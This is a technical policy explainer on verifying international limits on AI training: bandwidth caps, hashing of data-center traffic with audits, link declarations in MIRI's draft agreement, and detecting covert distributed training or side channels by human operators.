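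| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Training, with exchanges at every step | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, with exchanges every 500 steps | Spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, otherwise none |
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |

The training runs used Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. A limit of 1 MB/s would prevent the ordinary runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but it would leave plenty of room for text inference with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Image generation came close to the limit at only one request every two seconds, so a busier machine might exceed it. The limit would also be too low for large groups of GPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate that 72 modern GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 need about 1.4 MB/s.

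DiLoCo cut the total transfer from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still caught the run because each exchange rose far above 1 MB/s, but the run did not try to spread out its traffic, which weakens the result. At 2 GB/s, the original 10 TB would take about 83 minutes. At a steady 1 MB/s, the 100 GB would take 28 hours, making the run about 20 times slower. If the test exchanged 16-bit numbers, rounding them to 4 bits would cut that to 7 hours, or five times slower than the original. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a limit should slow training by roughly a hundredfold. They also set a somewhat stricter alarm at 2 GB per hour, but they did not test a streaming version of DiLoCo against either threshold.

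The prototype has no defense against a dishonest operator, because the monitor is software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also covers only the main network connection and the links between GPUs within each machine. The test does show that the gap between ordinary training and inference is wide enough to measure with standard tools, at least for small models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning, and training methods that change only a small part of the weights, to future work.

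### Loading a model through a capped link

Even legitimate inference exceeds the limit at the start, because the model has to be loaded onto the GPUs. In the MIRI test, loading Llama 2 caused a spike well above 1 MB/s. Assuming two bytes per parameter for the Llama models and one for the six-trillion-parameter model, a strictly enforced cap would lengthen the loading time as follows.

| Model | 1 Mb/s | 1 MB/s | 1 Gb/s |
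|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 140 GB | 13 days | 39 hours | 19 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 810 GB | 75 days | 9.4 days | 1.8 hours |
| Six trillion parameters, 6 TB | 1.5 years | 69 days | 13 hours |

Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch with two positions, one for the capped speed and one for a normal speed such as 400 Gb/s. The operator could use the fast position once every 48 hours, for example, and cameras or inspectors could check the switch's position. At 400 Gb/s, six terabytes would load in two minutes, but any other data could also cross the link while the switch is in the fast position.

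Sarbakysh and Moskvin list three other remedies, including judging total traffic over a longer period and exempting short, infrequent bursts. Both are easy to set up, but a DiLoCo exchange is also a short, infrequent burst, and for an 8-billion-parameter model it is much smaller than the burst from loading Llama 2. Exempting only inbound traffic would help, because loading a model sends data one way, while synchronization sends it both ways.

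The third, stronger remedy is for the operator to first send the weights to a server that the verifier trusts. The server checks that the model is on an approved list, then passes it to the group at full speed. All other traffic remains capped, so the cap can stay very low. This would also hinder reinforcement learning, because its constantly changing weights would not be on the list and would have to go through the capped link.

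### Moving the cap to the edge of the building

Capping the links of a 72-GPU group works because a large training run does not fit inside the group, but it would fit inside a building with 200,000 GPUs. The building would have the equivalent of about 2,780 groups, with enough GPU memory for 78 copies of the training data that Lucid's 60-trillion-parameter model needs. Its chips could complete the 69-million-GPU-hour run in about two weeks. A cap on only the building's external links would not limit the traffic between those chips.

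Lucid's allowance per GPU would also add up to a very high limit for the site:

200,000 GPUs ÷ 72 GPUs per group × 1 Gb/s per group ≈ 2,800 Gb/s, or 2.8 Tb/s

The table compares this with the synchronization formula from the previous section, using 10-second steps, and with the estimated text traffic of an inference site.

| Traffic | Rate | Share of 2.8 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 4 bits, every 24 steps | 17 Gb/s | 0.6% |
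| One trillion parameters, 16 bits, every step | 1,600 Gb/s | 58% |
| 60 trillion parameters, 4 bits, every 24 steps | 1,000 Gb/s | 36% |
| Outbound text from an inference site | 600 Gb/s | 22% |

Low-communication training needs so little of the allowance that the cap would not affect it. Two such sites could even train a trillion-parameter model conventionally, with a full exchange at every step.

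A verifier could instead set the site's cap from its actual traffic. If the site sends 600 Gb/s of text, 10% headroom leaves 60 Gb/s free, more than three times what the trillion-parameter run needs. The inbound cap could be tighter. A site that receives only 11 Gb/s of prompts could manage with a cap of 15 Gb/s, and with 4 Gb/s to spare, the two sites would have to exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every 24. Image-heavy requests would raise the inbound cap back to hundreds of gigabits per second.

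A site that only trains models can accept a much lower cap. At 1 Gb/s, DeepSeek's 130 TB of training text would arrive in 12 days, and the link would then have room for logs and administration. If two such sites used their full 1 Gb/s for synchronization, they could exchange a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits only once every 400 steps, or once every 4,000 steps at 100 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart cite a test in which a 1.1-billion-parameter model lost a little quality with 125 steps between exchanges and more with 500. A cheater might therefore tolerate a cap of 1 Gb/s, but a cap of 100 Mb/s would force intervals far longer than those tested. The dataset would also take four months to arrive at 100 Mb/s, so the operator would need an approved faster route for it, as for finished models.

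A cap on a facility's external links makes it hard for two facilities that each stay below a training limit to combine into one that exceeds it, but it doesn't limit the size of a run inside either facility. The smaller the facility, the more this cap resembles Lucid's cap on a group. The 60-trillion-parameter model needs the fast memory of about 1,130 GPUs, so a site with fewer would have to send activations over its external links, as Lucid's groups would.

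## Recording everything that crosses with the Secure Gateway Device

A meter or a cap limits how much data can leave a site but cannot show whether that data is a model or a million answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes keeping a hash of everything that crosses the external links. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the design in April 2026. The design is the most thorough version of external-link monitoring to date.

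The hashes come from the Secure Gateway Device. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the underlying data. At any later time, the verifier can pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data and show which computation it came from. The operator therefore cannot rewrite the record.

### A packet's path through the device

A customer's request normally reaches the site encrypted. A gateway just inside the building decrypts it, and the request then passes through the Secure Gateway Device on its way to the servers. The answer takes the same route in reverse. A large site would use many of these devices, perhaps one for each block of several thousand chips.

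If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator keeps the keys so that auditors can decrypt the data later. This fails if the chips have sealed compartments that hide the keys even from the data center's owner, a design described in Cankaya's research note on network taps. NVIDIA plans to extend this protection across its systems, but most leading AI chips do not yet encrypt the traffic between them.

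The device first cleans the packet's header. Some header fields, such as the number from which a connection starts counting its data, can take almost any value, so they could carry a hidden message that checks of the content would miss. The device overwrites these fields with random values, because fixed ones would make connections easy to hijack. Neither side can choose the values alone. Each side's number generator commits to a list of values, both then reveal their lists, and the device combines the two bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one list was random. The two sides prepare these numbers in advance so that packets don't have to wait for them. The device also keeps a table of old and new values, which takes about 200 bytes per connection, to match replies to their original connections.

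Next, the device briefly holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no information. Cankaya and colleagues use a window of 10 milliseconds as an example. A language model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token, so users would hardly notice the delay.

The device also computes a hash over the contents of a fixed number of packets. It leaves out the headers because operators seldom store them and so could not reproduce a hash that included them. The hashes then travel to the verifier over a dedicated optical fiber, and both sides record when they arrive.

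### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The verifier needs to know that the device hashes everything correctly, and the operator needs to know that it sends out nothing except hashes. A chip that both sides trusted would meet both needs, but rival states have no good way to make one. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper for MIRI, Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

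The design relies on optical splitters instead. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibers are fused together, so part of the light crosses into the second fiber. A splitter contains no chip or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

A splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the operator a copy of every bit that the verifier receives. The operator already has the original data, so it can compute the same hashes on its own machines and compare. The verifier's chip might still send hidden signals through the timing or brightness of the light. To prevent this, the operator's equipment receives the hashes and resends them on a schedule. This would let the operator alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the resent signal to the verifier's chip for checking.

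An operator might worry that the verifier's device is editing customers' requests or the answers to them. Cankaya's research note suggests protecting this traffic with the same method, by placing splitters before and after the device so that the operator can compare the two streams.

### Protecting the content behind the hashes

Nobody can compute the original data from a hash, but a verifier could guess the data, hash each guess and look for a match. This would be easy if each hash covered a single streamed token in standard packaging. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could read every answer using a table of about 200,000 hashes.

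Longer passages are much harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues assume a specialized chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second, the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If any token can follow any other, the longest passage it could be sure to crack has n tokens, where

200,000ⁿ = 5.2 × 10²⁰, so n ≈ 3.9

Real language is more predictable. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, the limit rises:

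1,000ⁿ = 5.2 × 10²⁰, so n ≈ 6.9

Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over about 100 packets, which removes the problem even if each packet holds one token.

Larger groups also save storage. A site with 100,000 GPUs that hashed every token separately would produce 200 PB of hashes a year, compared with 2 PB at 100 packets per hash. But to check a hash, auditors have to reproduce everything it covers, so with one hash a month they would have to repeat a month of the site's work.

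### The audit

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the site sends a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator records this in a table, so when the verifier challenges that hash, the operator knows which two prompts and answers to supply.

Cankaya's working paper describes the audit in the most detail. The audit takes place in a sealed facility inside the data center, so confidential data never leave the site. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters from separate suppliers. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster.

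1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them in over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the data behind them and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the challenged hash.
4. Each cluster reruns the declared computation and compares the output with the recorded one.
5. Software checks the work against the agreement, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
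6. The clusters compare their verdicts and release a short result only if they agree.

An audit can go wrong in three ways, which differ in seriousness. If the operator cannot produce data that match the hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the computation, or the setup may have a technical fault. If the clusters disagree with one another, nothing leaves the facility and an investigation begins. Cankaya does not say how an investigation should work, which is a serious gap because mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but the audit won't deter cheating if operators can always blame a malfunction.

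Auditors need to check only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false, k random challenges find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges, which have a 96% probability of detecting false records if 0.1% of all records are false. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the size of the site.

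### What the audit adds for each signal

A stolen checkpoint can be a much smaller share of the traffic than 0.1%. At the 200,000-GPU inference site, outbound traffic is an estimated 6.5 PB a day, so 1 TB is only 0.015% of it. Suppose the operator sends out 1 TB of weights and records them as ordinary answers. If each hash covers the same amount of data and a rerun always exposes the false records, the expected number of hits is

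challenges per day × size of the transfer ÷ daily outbound traffic

With 3,200 challenges a day, this comes to about 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of catching the transfer. With 20,000 a day, the chance rises to 95%, and the auditors would still rerun only about one request in 86,000. Because the formula does not include the number of days, spreading the checkpoint over three months hides it from a byte count but does not lower the chance that a random challenge will hit part of it.

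The operator could instead label the weights as a backup of customer files. In the working paper, the operator can give the verifier a list describing the data behind the hashes, with labels such as "file download", and the facility can confirm those labels. Large file transfers are few enough for the verifier to challenge every one.

Synchronization is easier to catch because it continues for weeks. Even with its traffic cut a hundredfold, the Motif-sized run would send about 12 TB a day, and 3,200 daily challenges would have a 99.7% chance of sampling some of that traffic on the first day. If the operator has declared the run, the auditors can repeat a training step and check that it produces the recorded update. An undeclared stream of updates would match no declared computation. Auditors can thus use recorded content to distinguish permitted from hidden training traffic, which they cannot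 do with only a flow record between two sites.

The audit adds less for incoming datasets. If a 60 TB file of training text goes to the site's storage, auditors will see what it is as soon as they challenge any part of it. But the audit cannot reveal whether the operator also trains on its customers' requests, because the answers will match when rerun either way. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden data coming in. They suggest that a device could rewrite requests while keeping their meaning, but this might make the answers worse, and they leave it to later research.

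The audit is also meant to show that the chips had no time for hidden work. If enough random samples pass, the verifier can add up the declared work and compare the total with the most the site's chips could have done. This works well for a busy site, but if demand is low at night, the declared work can all be genuine and still leave thousands of chips free.

Power meters could help account for those chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines this approach but has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter cannot confirm it. An audit of hashes could supply that evidence. However, the paper also stresses that the operator controls the chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle states, which makes it harder to convert power use into an amount of computing.

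### Parts, storage and precedents

Cankaya's research note prices the equipment for 60 terabits per second (Tb/s), a hundred times the estimated traffic of the 200,000-GPU site. Each 400 Gb/s of traffic needs one field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and two transceivers, which convert light to electrical signals and back:

150 FPGAs × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000

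Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion. The parts would add roughly 0.01% to that. This figure covers chips that read and hash packets, but not the rest of the Secure Gateway Device, such as its header cleaning and duplicate checks. It also excludes guards, cameras and other physical security. Even at ten times the price, the equipment would cost about 0.1% as much as the site.

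Storing the data costs much more than hashing it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs would send out 1,260 PB of streamed text a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. At the same price per drive, storing a year of traffic at 600 Gb/s would cost about €42 million, or about half a percent of the cost of Colossus 1. At 60 Tb/s, the drives would cost €4.2 billion, so the whole system would be expensive even though the tap hardware is cheap. An operator could reduce the cost by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the packaging later, by compressing the text, or by agreeing on a shorter storage period.

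Keeping every conversation for a year would also create a privacy problem. Some AI services promise customers not to log their requests or to erase them immediately, and the audit would require the operators to break that promise.

The device also has to be reliable, because all traffic passes through it. At $2 per million output tokens, the site's estimated output is worth about $52 million a day, so operators would insist on spare units.

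Stock exchanges already use similar hardware. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, has installed 60 Arista devices that copy and timestamp network traffic. European financial rules require accurate records, and some traders have good reason to hide what they do. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency has approved an FPGA-based network card from Infodas for German, EU and NATO information classified as secret. These examples show that FPGAs can record fast traffic where people try to cheat, but not that two hostile parties can share a device, since an exchange chooses and controls its own equipment.

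### The 40 Mb/s that a rerun cannot account for

Rerunning a model does not always reproduce its answer exactly. Chips round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the next token. An audit has to tolerate such differences, and a dishonest operator could exploit this tolerance.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could leave this way without failing an audit. They start from a test by Rinberg and colleagues on a model with 30 billion parameters, in which at most 0.5% of the information in each token remained unverifiable. A token from that model's vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so the remainder is roughly 0.1 bits:

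200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 Mb/s

At that rate, 1 TB could leave in 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the operator controls all the answers. It also assumes that a result from one fairly small model applies to the whole site. Still, 40 Mb/s is almost twice the 21 Mb/s cap that would keep the 4-bit release of Kimi K3 from leaving within a week. More challenges would not help, because each answer would pass.

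The main remedy is to make inference exactly reproducible, so the audit needs no tolerance. Models already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests processed together) are the same. DeepSeek has released software that keeps results identical even when the batch size changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. In the working paper, Cankaya argues that most operators would not need to change much. Of the settings that affect rounding, only the batch size varies from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as a single number.

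The auditors could then rerun the work on identical chips or imitate the chips' rounding in software. Cankaya has done this in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the program is a proof of concept and not optimized for speed. Nobody has yet shown that auditors could do this for a leading model at the scale a treaty would require.

If reproducible inference works, very little leakage should remain. Cankaya's research note puts it at around 100 bits per second for a well-controlled site, a rate at which leaking 1 TB would take about 2,500 years. The note calls such figures "informed guesses at best", because nobody outside the companies knows what else crosses the edge of an AI data center. Rerunning a model cannot reproduce temperature readings or error logs, for example, so the agreement would have to limit how much of this data leaves the site.

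Even a very slow leak could matter if the secret is small. Weights take up terabytes, but the answer to a hidden question may fit in a few hundred bytes.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data, might eventually replace the sealed facility. In one test that the working paper cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,200 proofs a day would take 30 GPUs. Cankaya extrapolates that a model a hundred times larger would need about 300, which a 200,000-GPU site could easily spare. However, current proofs do not reproduce the chips' exact rounding, so they would not yet remove the 40 Mb/s.

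### Progress toward a prototype

When the design was published, the Secure Gateway Device had been implemented only as a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, less than a ten-thousandth of the site's estimated traffic, though dedicated hardware would be far faster. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. It could consist of one inference server, one FPGA-based gateway and one server for audits.

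The June version of the paper still calls for such a demonstration, though engineers have built individual parts. Researchers at Rice University programmed a network switch to clean headers and smooth timing at 100 Gb/s, but both parties to a treaty would have to trust that switch. According to Cankaya's working paper, nobody has yet built the same function directly into an FPGA's circuits, which would be harder to tamper with.

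*Fides*, an open-source project, provides a software testbed for a tap that hashes packets and permits only inference. Its project page summarizes a progress report by Amodo Design, a hardware company developing network taps and recomputation for verification. Amodo considers 17 pieces of engineering work necessary and graded only four as active. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes technical demonstrations as still at an early stage and short of people and money. There is no public record of a complete device operating on real data center traffic.

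### Whether taps inside the building are still necessary

Cankaya argues in a research note that perfect monitoring of the external links would make internal taps unnecessary. To use its chips, an operator has to send them instructions and data and get results back, and all of this must cross the edge of the building. If the verifier can account for every bit that leaves, the results of hidden work cannot get out.

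The argument depends on there being no other link, which the device itself cannot prove, and on the operator needing the results outside. An operator could secretly train a model and keep it in the building until it withdraws from the agreement. The external record would show no violation until then, and the other parties would learn of the model only once it was ready to use. If an agreement restricts training itself, stopping the results from leaving the building may be too late.

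Taps on the internal storage network could reveal such a run while it is happening, because they would record which datasets and models the chips load and when the chips save checkpoints. Cankaya estimates in a research note that hashing all storage traffic would cost 0.3% to 0.5% as much as the site itself, or $28 million to $47 million for Colossus 1.

The links between the chips carry too much data to hash in full. The note proposes a splitter on every link between blocks of 256 GPUs and an optical switch that sends one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per block, or 0.2% of the block's price. A small sample is useful because each set of gradients is practically unique to the model and text that produced it, so auditors can repeat the declared training step and check whether they get the same numbers.

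Internal taps also miss some traffic. Many of the fastest connections run over copper cables inside a rack, which light splitters cannot tap. Tapping copper would require help from chip or switch manufacturers and at least a year of preparation. Google's largest groups of AI chips contain more than 9,000 processors, so a whole frontier training run could take place within one group without crossing a tap between groups. Supply is also a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that 15 million H100-equivalents are in use. Installing one optical switch for every 256 GPUs would take about 58,600 switches, nearly six times the number that manufacturers produced in 2023.

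As a compromise for inference sites, the working paper suggests drawing the monitored boundary around each block of a few hundred GPUs instead of the whole building. Each block would have its own Secure Gateway Device, much as each of Lucid Computing's groups has its own capped link. Traffic between blocks would cross a tap, so an operator could not secretly combine blocks into a large training run. Permitted training needs fast connections among many blocks, so a training site would still need a larger boundary or sampling on its internal network.

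Cankaya's research note recommends installing external taps first, adding storage taps over the following months, and sampling the links between chips over several years. External taps are by far the cheapest, and they can start recording before the audit methods are ready because the verifier can challenge old hashes for as long as the operator keeps the data. But until inference is exactly reproducible, storage taps would add the most, because they can detect an undeclared model being loaded or saved even if the external record looks normal.

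## Declaring links and sites in MIRI's draft agreement

A verifier can meter, cap or hash only the links it knows about, so an agreement has to specify which sites and cables operators must declare. MIRI's technical governance team drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform) and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. Owners would have to keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in declared facilities.

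### Why the draft uses 25 Gb/s

The draft does not define an external link. It defines a "covered chip cluster", which must be in a declared facility, and uses links to decide which chips belong to the same cluster. Chips count as one networked cluster if any of these conditions holds:

- they are in the same place;
- the machines that contain them have more than 25 Gb/s of bandwidth between them in total;
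- a network joins them so that they can work on the same job.

The rules cover a cluster if it has more computing power or more memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Chips in the same location count as a cluster however slow the cables between them, so the definition includes every ordinary AI data center. The bandwidth condition matters for chips that an owner has spread over several buildings.

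Scher and colleagues wanted a figure high enough that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident, but low enough to make it hard to train a model across many small groups of chips. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than 25 Gb/s, and the networks inside AI data centers are much faster. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), developers generally considered consumer connections too slow for training.

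Low-communication training weakens that reasoning. The trillion-parameter run described earlier needs only 17 Gb/s in each direction between two sites, which is below the limit. The draft would still forbid undeclared sites from working together, but the verifier would have to prove that they did. As MIRI points out, the owner of one small group of chips could deny it.

The 25 Gb/s figure is also not a cap. Two declared data centers may exchange any amount of data unless the coalition's technical body decides otherwise. The draft lets that body restrict bandwidth between chips, or between chips and their data center's network, but does not mention the cables that leave the building.

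### Rahman's simulation of small hidden sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculated what an evader could train on sites just below the registration limit. Each simulated site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, and most of the calculations assume a 100 Mb/s internet connection. The evader has 740 days. The simulator takes its efficiency figures from published experiments and applies two discounts:

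useful computing = total computing × efficiency of distributed training

quality-adjusted computing = useful computing × penalty for a poorly sized model

The first discount covers the losses from infrequent exchanges, compression and averaging many copies of the model. The second arises because a site's memory limits the size of the model, and a small model gains less and less from additional text. For a run on 34 sites, the efficiency is 37% and the penalty factor is 0.625, so it does about as well as a well-planned run in one data center with 23% as much computation.

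| Useful computing | Cheapest arrangement at 100 Mb/s | Memory per site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit | 2 sites with 16 H100s each | 1,280 GB | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 sites with 16 GH200s each | 2,304 GB | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 sites with 50 A100s each | 4,000 GB | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 sites with 16 H100s each | 1,280 GB | $3.8 billion |

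For the larger runs, Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. A later model, Covenant-72B, supports the assumptions about compression. It has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained over the internet using 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality. The simulator also assumes that the evader has enough fresh text, which may not be true for the largest runs.

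The first version of MIRI's definition counted only computing power. Fifty of NVIDIA's older A100 chips have about as much computing power as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so an unregistered site using A100s could hold a much larger model. In response to Rahman's work, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. The limit reduces the size of the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

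In April 2026, MIRI reported that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published in May, gives the same factor of five but estimates the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The memory limit does not affect every arrangement in the simulation. The $1.6 million run that breaks the draft's training limit uses sites with exactly 1,280 GB, so its cost would not change. A faster connection also helps the evader. At 1 Gb/s, the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP is 16 sites with 16 H100s each, for $12.9 million. These sites comply with the memory limit, and their connections add up to only 16 Gb/s. The quality-adjusted total for these 16 sites is 11% lower than for the 34 sites in the table.

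Meters at declared facilities would not record any of this traffic if the hidden sites communicated only with one another. Each site sends less than 40 Mb/s, below the average US upload speed of 57 Mb/s, and could vary its traffic to resemble ordinary use. Rahman therefore does not recommend bandwidth caps or general monitoring of internet traffic, and instead favors chip registries, whistleblower programs, the memory limit and inspections, partly because a large network of sites needs many technicians, any of whom could report it. External-link monitoring can help only when a declared facility exchanges data with the hidden network over a link the operator has declared.

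### What a link declaration would contain

The draft requires each country to register its covered clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, along with their "associated interconnects". Engineers usually use "interconnect" for the connections between chips, so an operator could describe the internal network in full and leave out every external link. The draft also allows monitors to measure "networking characteristics" at declared sites, but does not require a list of external links.

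A useful declaration would need much more detail. Table entries marked "inference" follow from the ways traffic could bypass a meter, and the draft does not require them.

| Entry | What the operator would report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Site and chips | Location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers | MIRI draft |
| Internal network | Connections between the chips | MIRI draft |
| Fibers in use | Every fiber, its route into the building, the port where it ends and the wavelengths it carries | Inference |
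| Carrier and capacity | The owner or telecom company, the contracted speed and the highest speed the equipment allows | Inference |
| Far endpoint | The building and device at the other end, and the main destinations beyond it | Inference |
| Purpose | User requests, bulk storage, synchronization or administration, with normal traffic levels | Inference |
| Spare fibers | Every unused fiber and both of its ends | Inference |
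| Management connections | Backup lines, modems and remote access for equipment suppliers | Inference |
| Radio equipment | Wi-Fi, mobile, satellite and microwave equipment, and laser links through the air | Inference |
| Changes | Updates every 90 days | MIRI draft |
| | Advance notice of each new or altered link | Inference |

Spare fibers belong on the list because telecom companies usually lay cables with many more fibers than the customer needs at first. An operator can put an unused pair into service by plugging in a transceiver at each end, without any digging.

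Management connections are slow but easy to overlook. Many data centers have a separate broadband line or mobile modem so that engineers can reach the equipment when the main network fails. Suppliers of cooling and power systems may also have their own connections. At 10 Mb/s, an overlooked maintenance line could transmit the 4-bit release of Kimi K3 from the data center in two weeks.

The contracted speed can also understate how much data a link can carry. An operator might pay for 10 Gb/s on a fiber whose equipment can run at 100 Gb/s, or add a second wavelength of light to the same fiber. The declaration should therefore give the highest speed that the installed equipment allows.

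A register updated every 90 days is too slow for links, because at 10 Gb/s an operator could send the same model out over a cable in 21 minutes and then remove the cable. The draft has stricter rules for moving chips. The owner must give 14 days' notice, the technical body must approve, and inspectors may watch. An agreement could apply the same rules to links and require each new cable to stay unplugged until it has a meter. The draft allows emergency chip transfers if the owner reports them as soon as practicable, and repairs to a cut cable would need a similar exception.

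### Checking that the list is complete

The operator has to show that no other links exist, which is harder than showing that the declared ones do. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the goal a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. They describe four versions:

- an air gap, with no connections at all and encrypted files delivered by hand;
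- hardware that records all network traffic in a form the verifier can later check;
- gateways that encrypt everything leaving the site with keys from both the operator and the verifier;
- a combination of recording and two-key encryption.

All four depend on the same physical conditions. The equipment inside must have no other means of communication, the site must control who enters, and it must be impossible to bring in more hardware unnoticed. Harack and colleagues warn that small transmitters and drones make the last condition harder to guarantee.

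Inspectors could start by comparing the building plans with the actual walls, floors and roof. They would also count the ducts and check that each is either empty and sealed or contains only declared cables. According to Harack and colleagues, checking buildings and equipment against their specifications is well established.

The closest precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how countries declare their nuclear material and its locations. Inspectors then take measurements, verify the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA also publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easier to inspect. A similar guideline for data centers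 might require every cable to enter through one of two rooms, with the second as a backup.

Technicians would next trace each cable from the wall to its port and count the fibers inside. A standard fiber tester sends a pulse of light down a fiber and times the reflections to measure the fiber's length and locate many of its joints. If the declared far end is 40 km away but the fiber stops after 3 km, the operator has to explain the difference.

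The verifier could then compare the list with contracts, invoices and construction permits. A bill for four circuits at a site where only three were declared would reveal a mistake or a careless violation. These records are weaker evidence against a government, which could lay its own cable or order a telecom company to falsify the records.

After the first survey, seals and cameras can show whether anything has changed. Seals could cover unused fiber ends, duct covers and equipment cabinets, while cameras watch the cable rooms. The IAEA already works this way on a large scale. Scher and colleagues cite more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at more than 700 declared facilities, or about 33 seals and two cameras per facility. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be needed intensively at first, and later mainly for equipment changes, random checks and suspected violations.

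Baker reports that an early IAEA system focused on declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and some countries now also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear plants. For AI, the equivalent would be declaring nearby buildings, synchronization hubs without AI chips, and the telecom sites where the cables end.

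### Paths that do not look like network links

Even a complete list of cables can omit ways to send data. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the alternatives, including hidden optical fiber, radio signals from computer memory, signals on power cables, and ultrasound in metal or cooling water. A fiber can be less than a millimeter thick and fit inside almost any solid object.

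These paths differ greatly in speed. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips transmitted 100 kilobits per second (kb/s) by radio through 15 cm of concrete. Sending the 4-bit release of Kimi K3 at that rate would take four years. Another team sent 17 Mb/s through about 6 cm of steel with ultrasound, which would cut the time to eight days if the same speed were possible over a useful distance. The trillion-parameter synchronization example needs 17 Gb/s, a thousand times the ultrasound rate. Hidden fiber is the most plausible path in the survey at that speed, so inspectors looking for secret joint training should look for fiber first.

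MIRI's proposal does not try to block every signal. It aims to hold hidden communication to a few kilobits per second, using the physical limit on any channel:

maximum data rate = frequency range × log₂(1 + signal strength ÷ noise strength)

The verifier can weaken the signal with shielding and increase the noise with a jammer. Limiting a frequency range one gigahertz wide to 1 kb/s requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Sending Kimi K3's 4-bit release at 5 kb/s would take 79 years.

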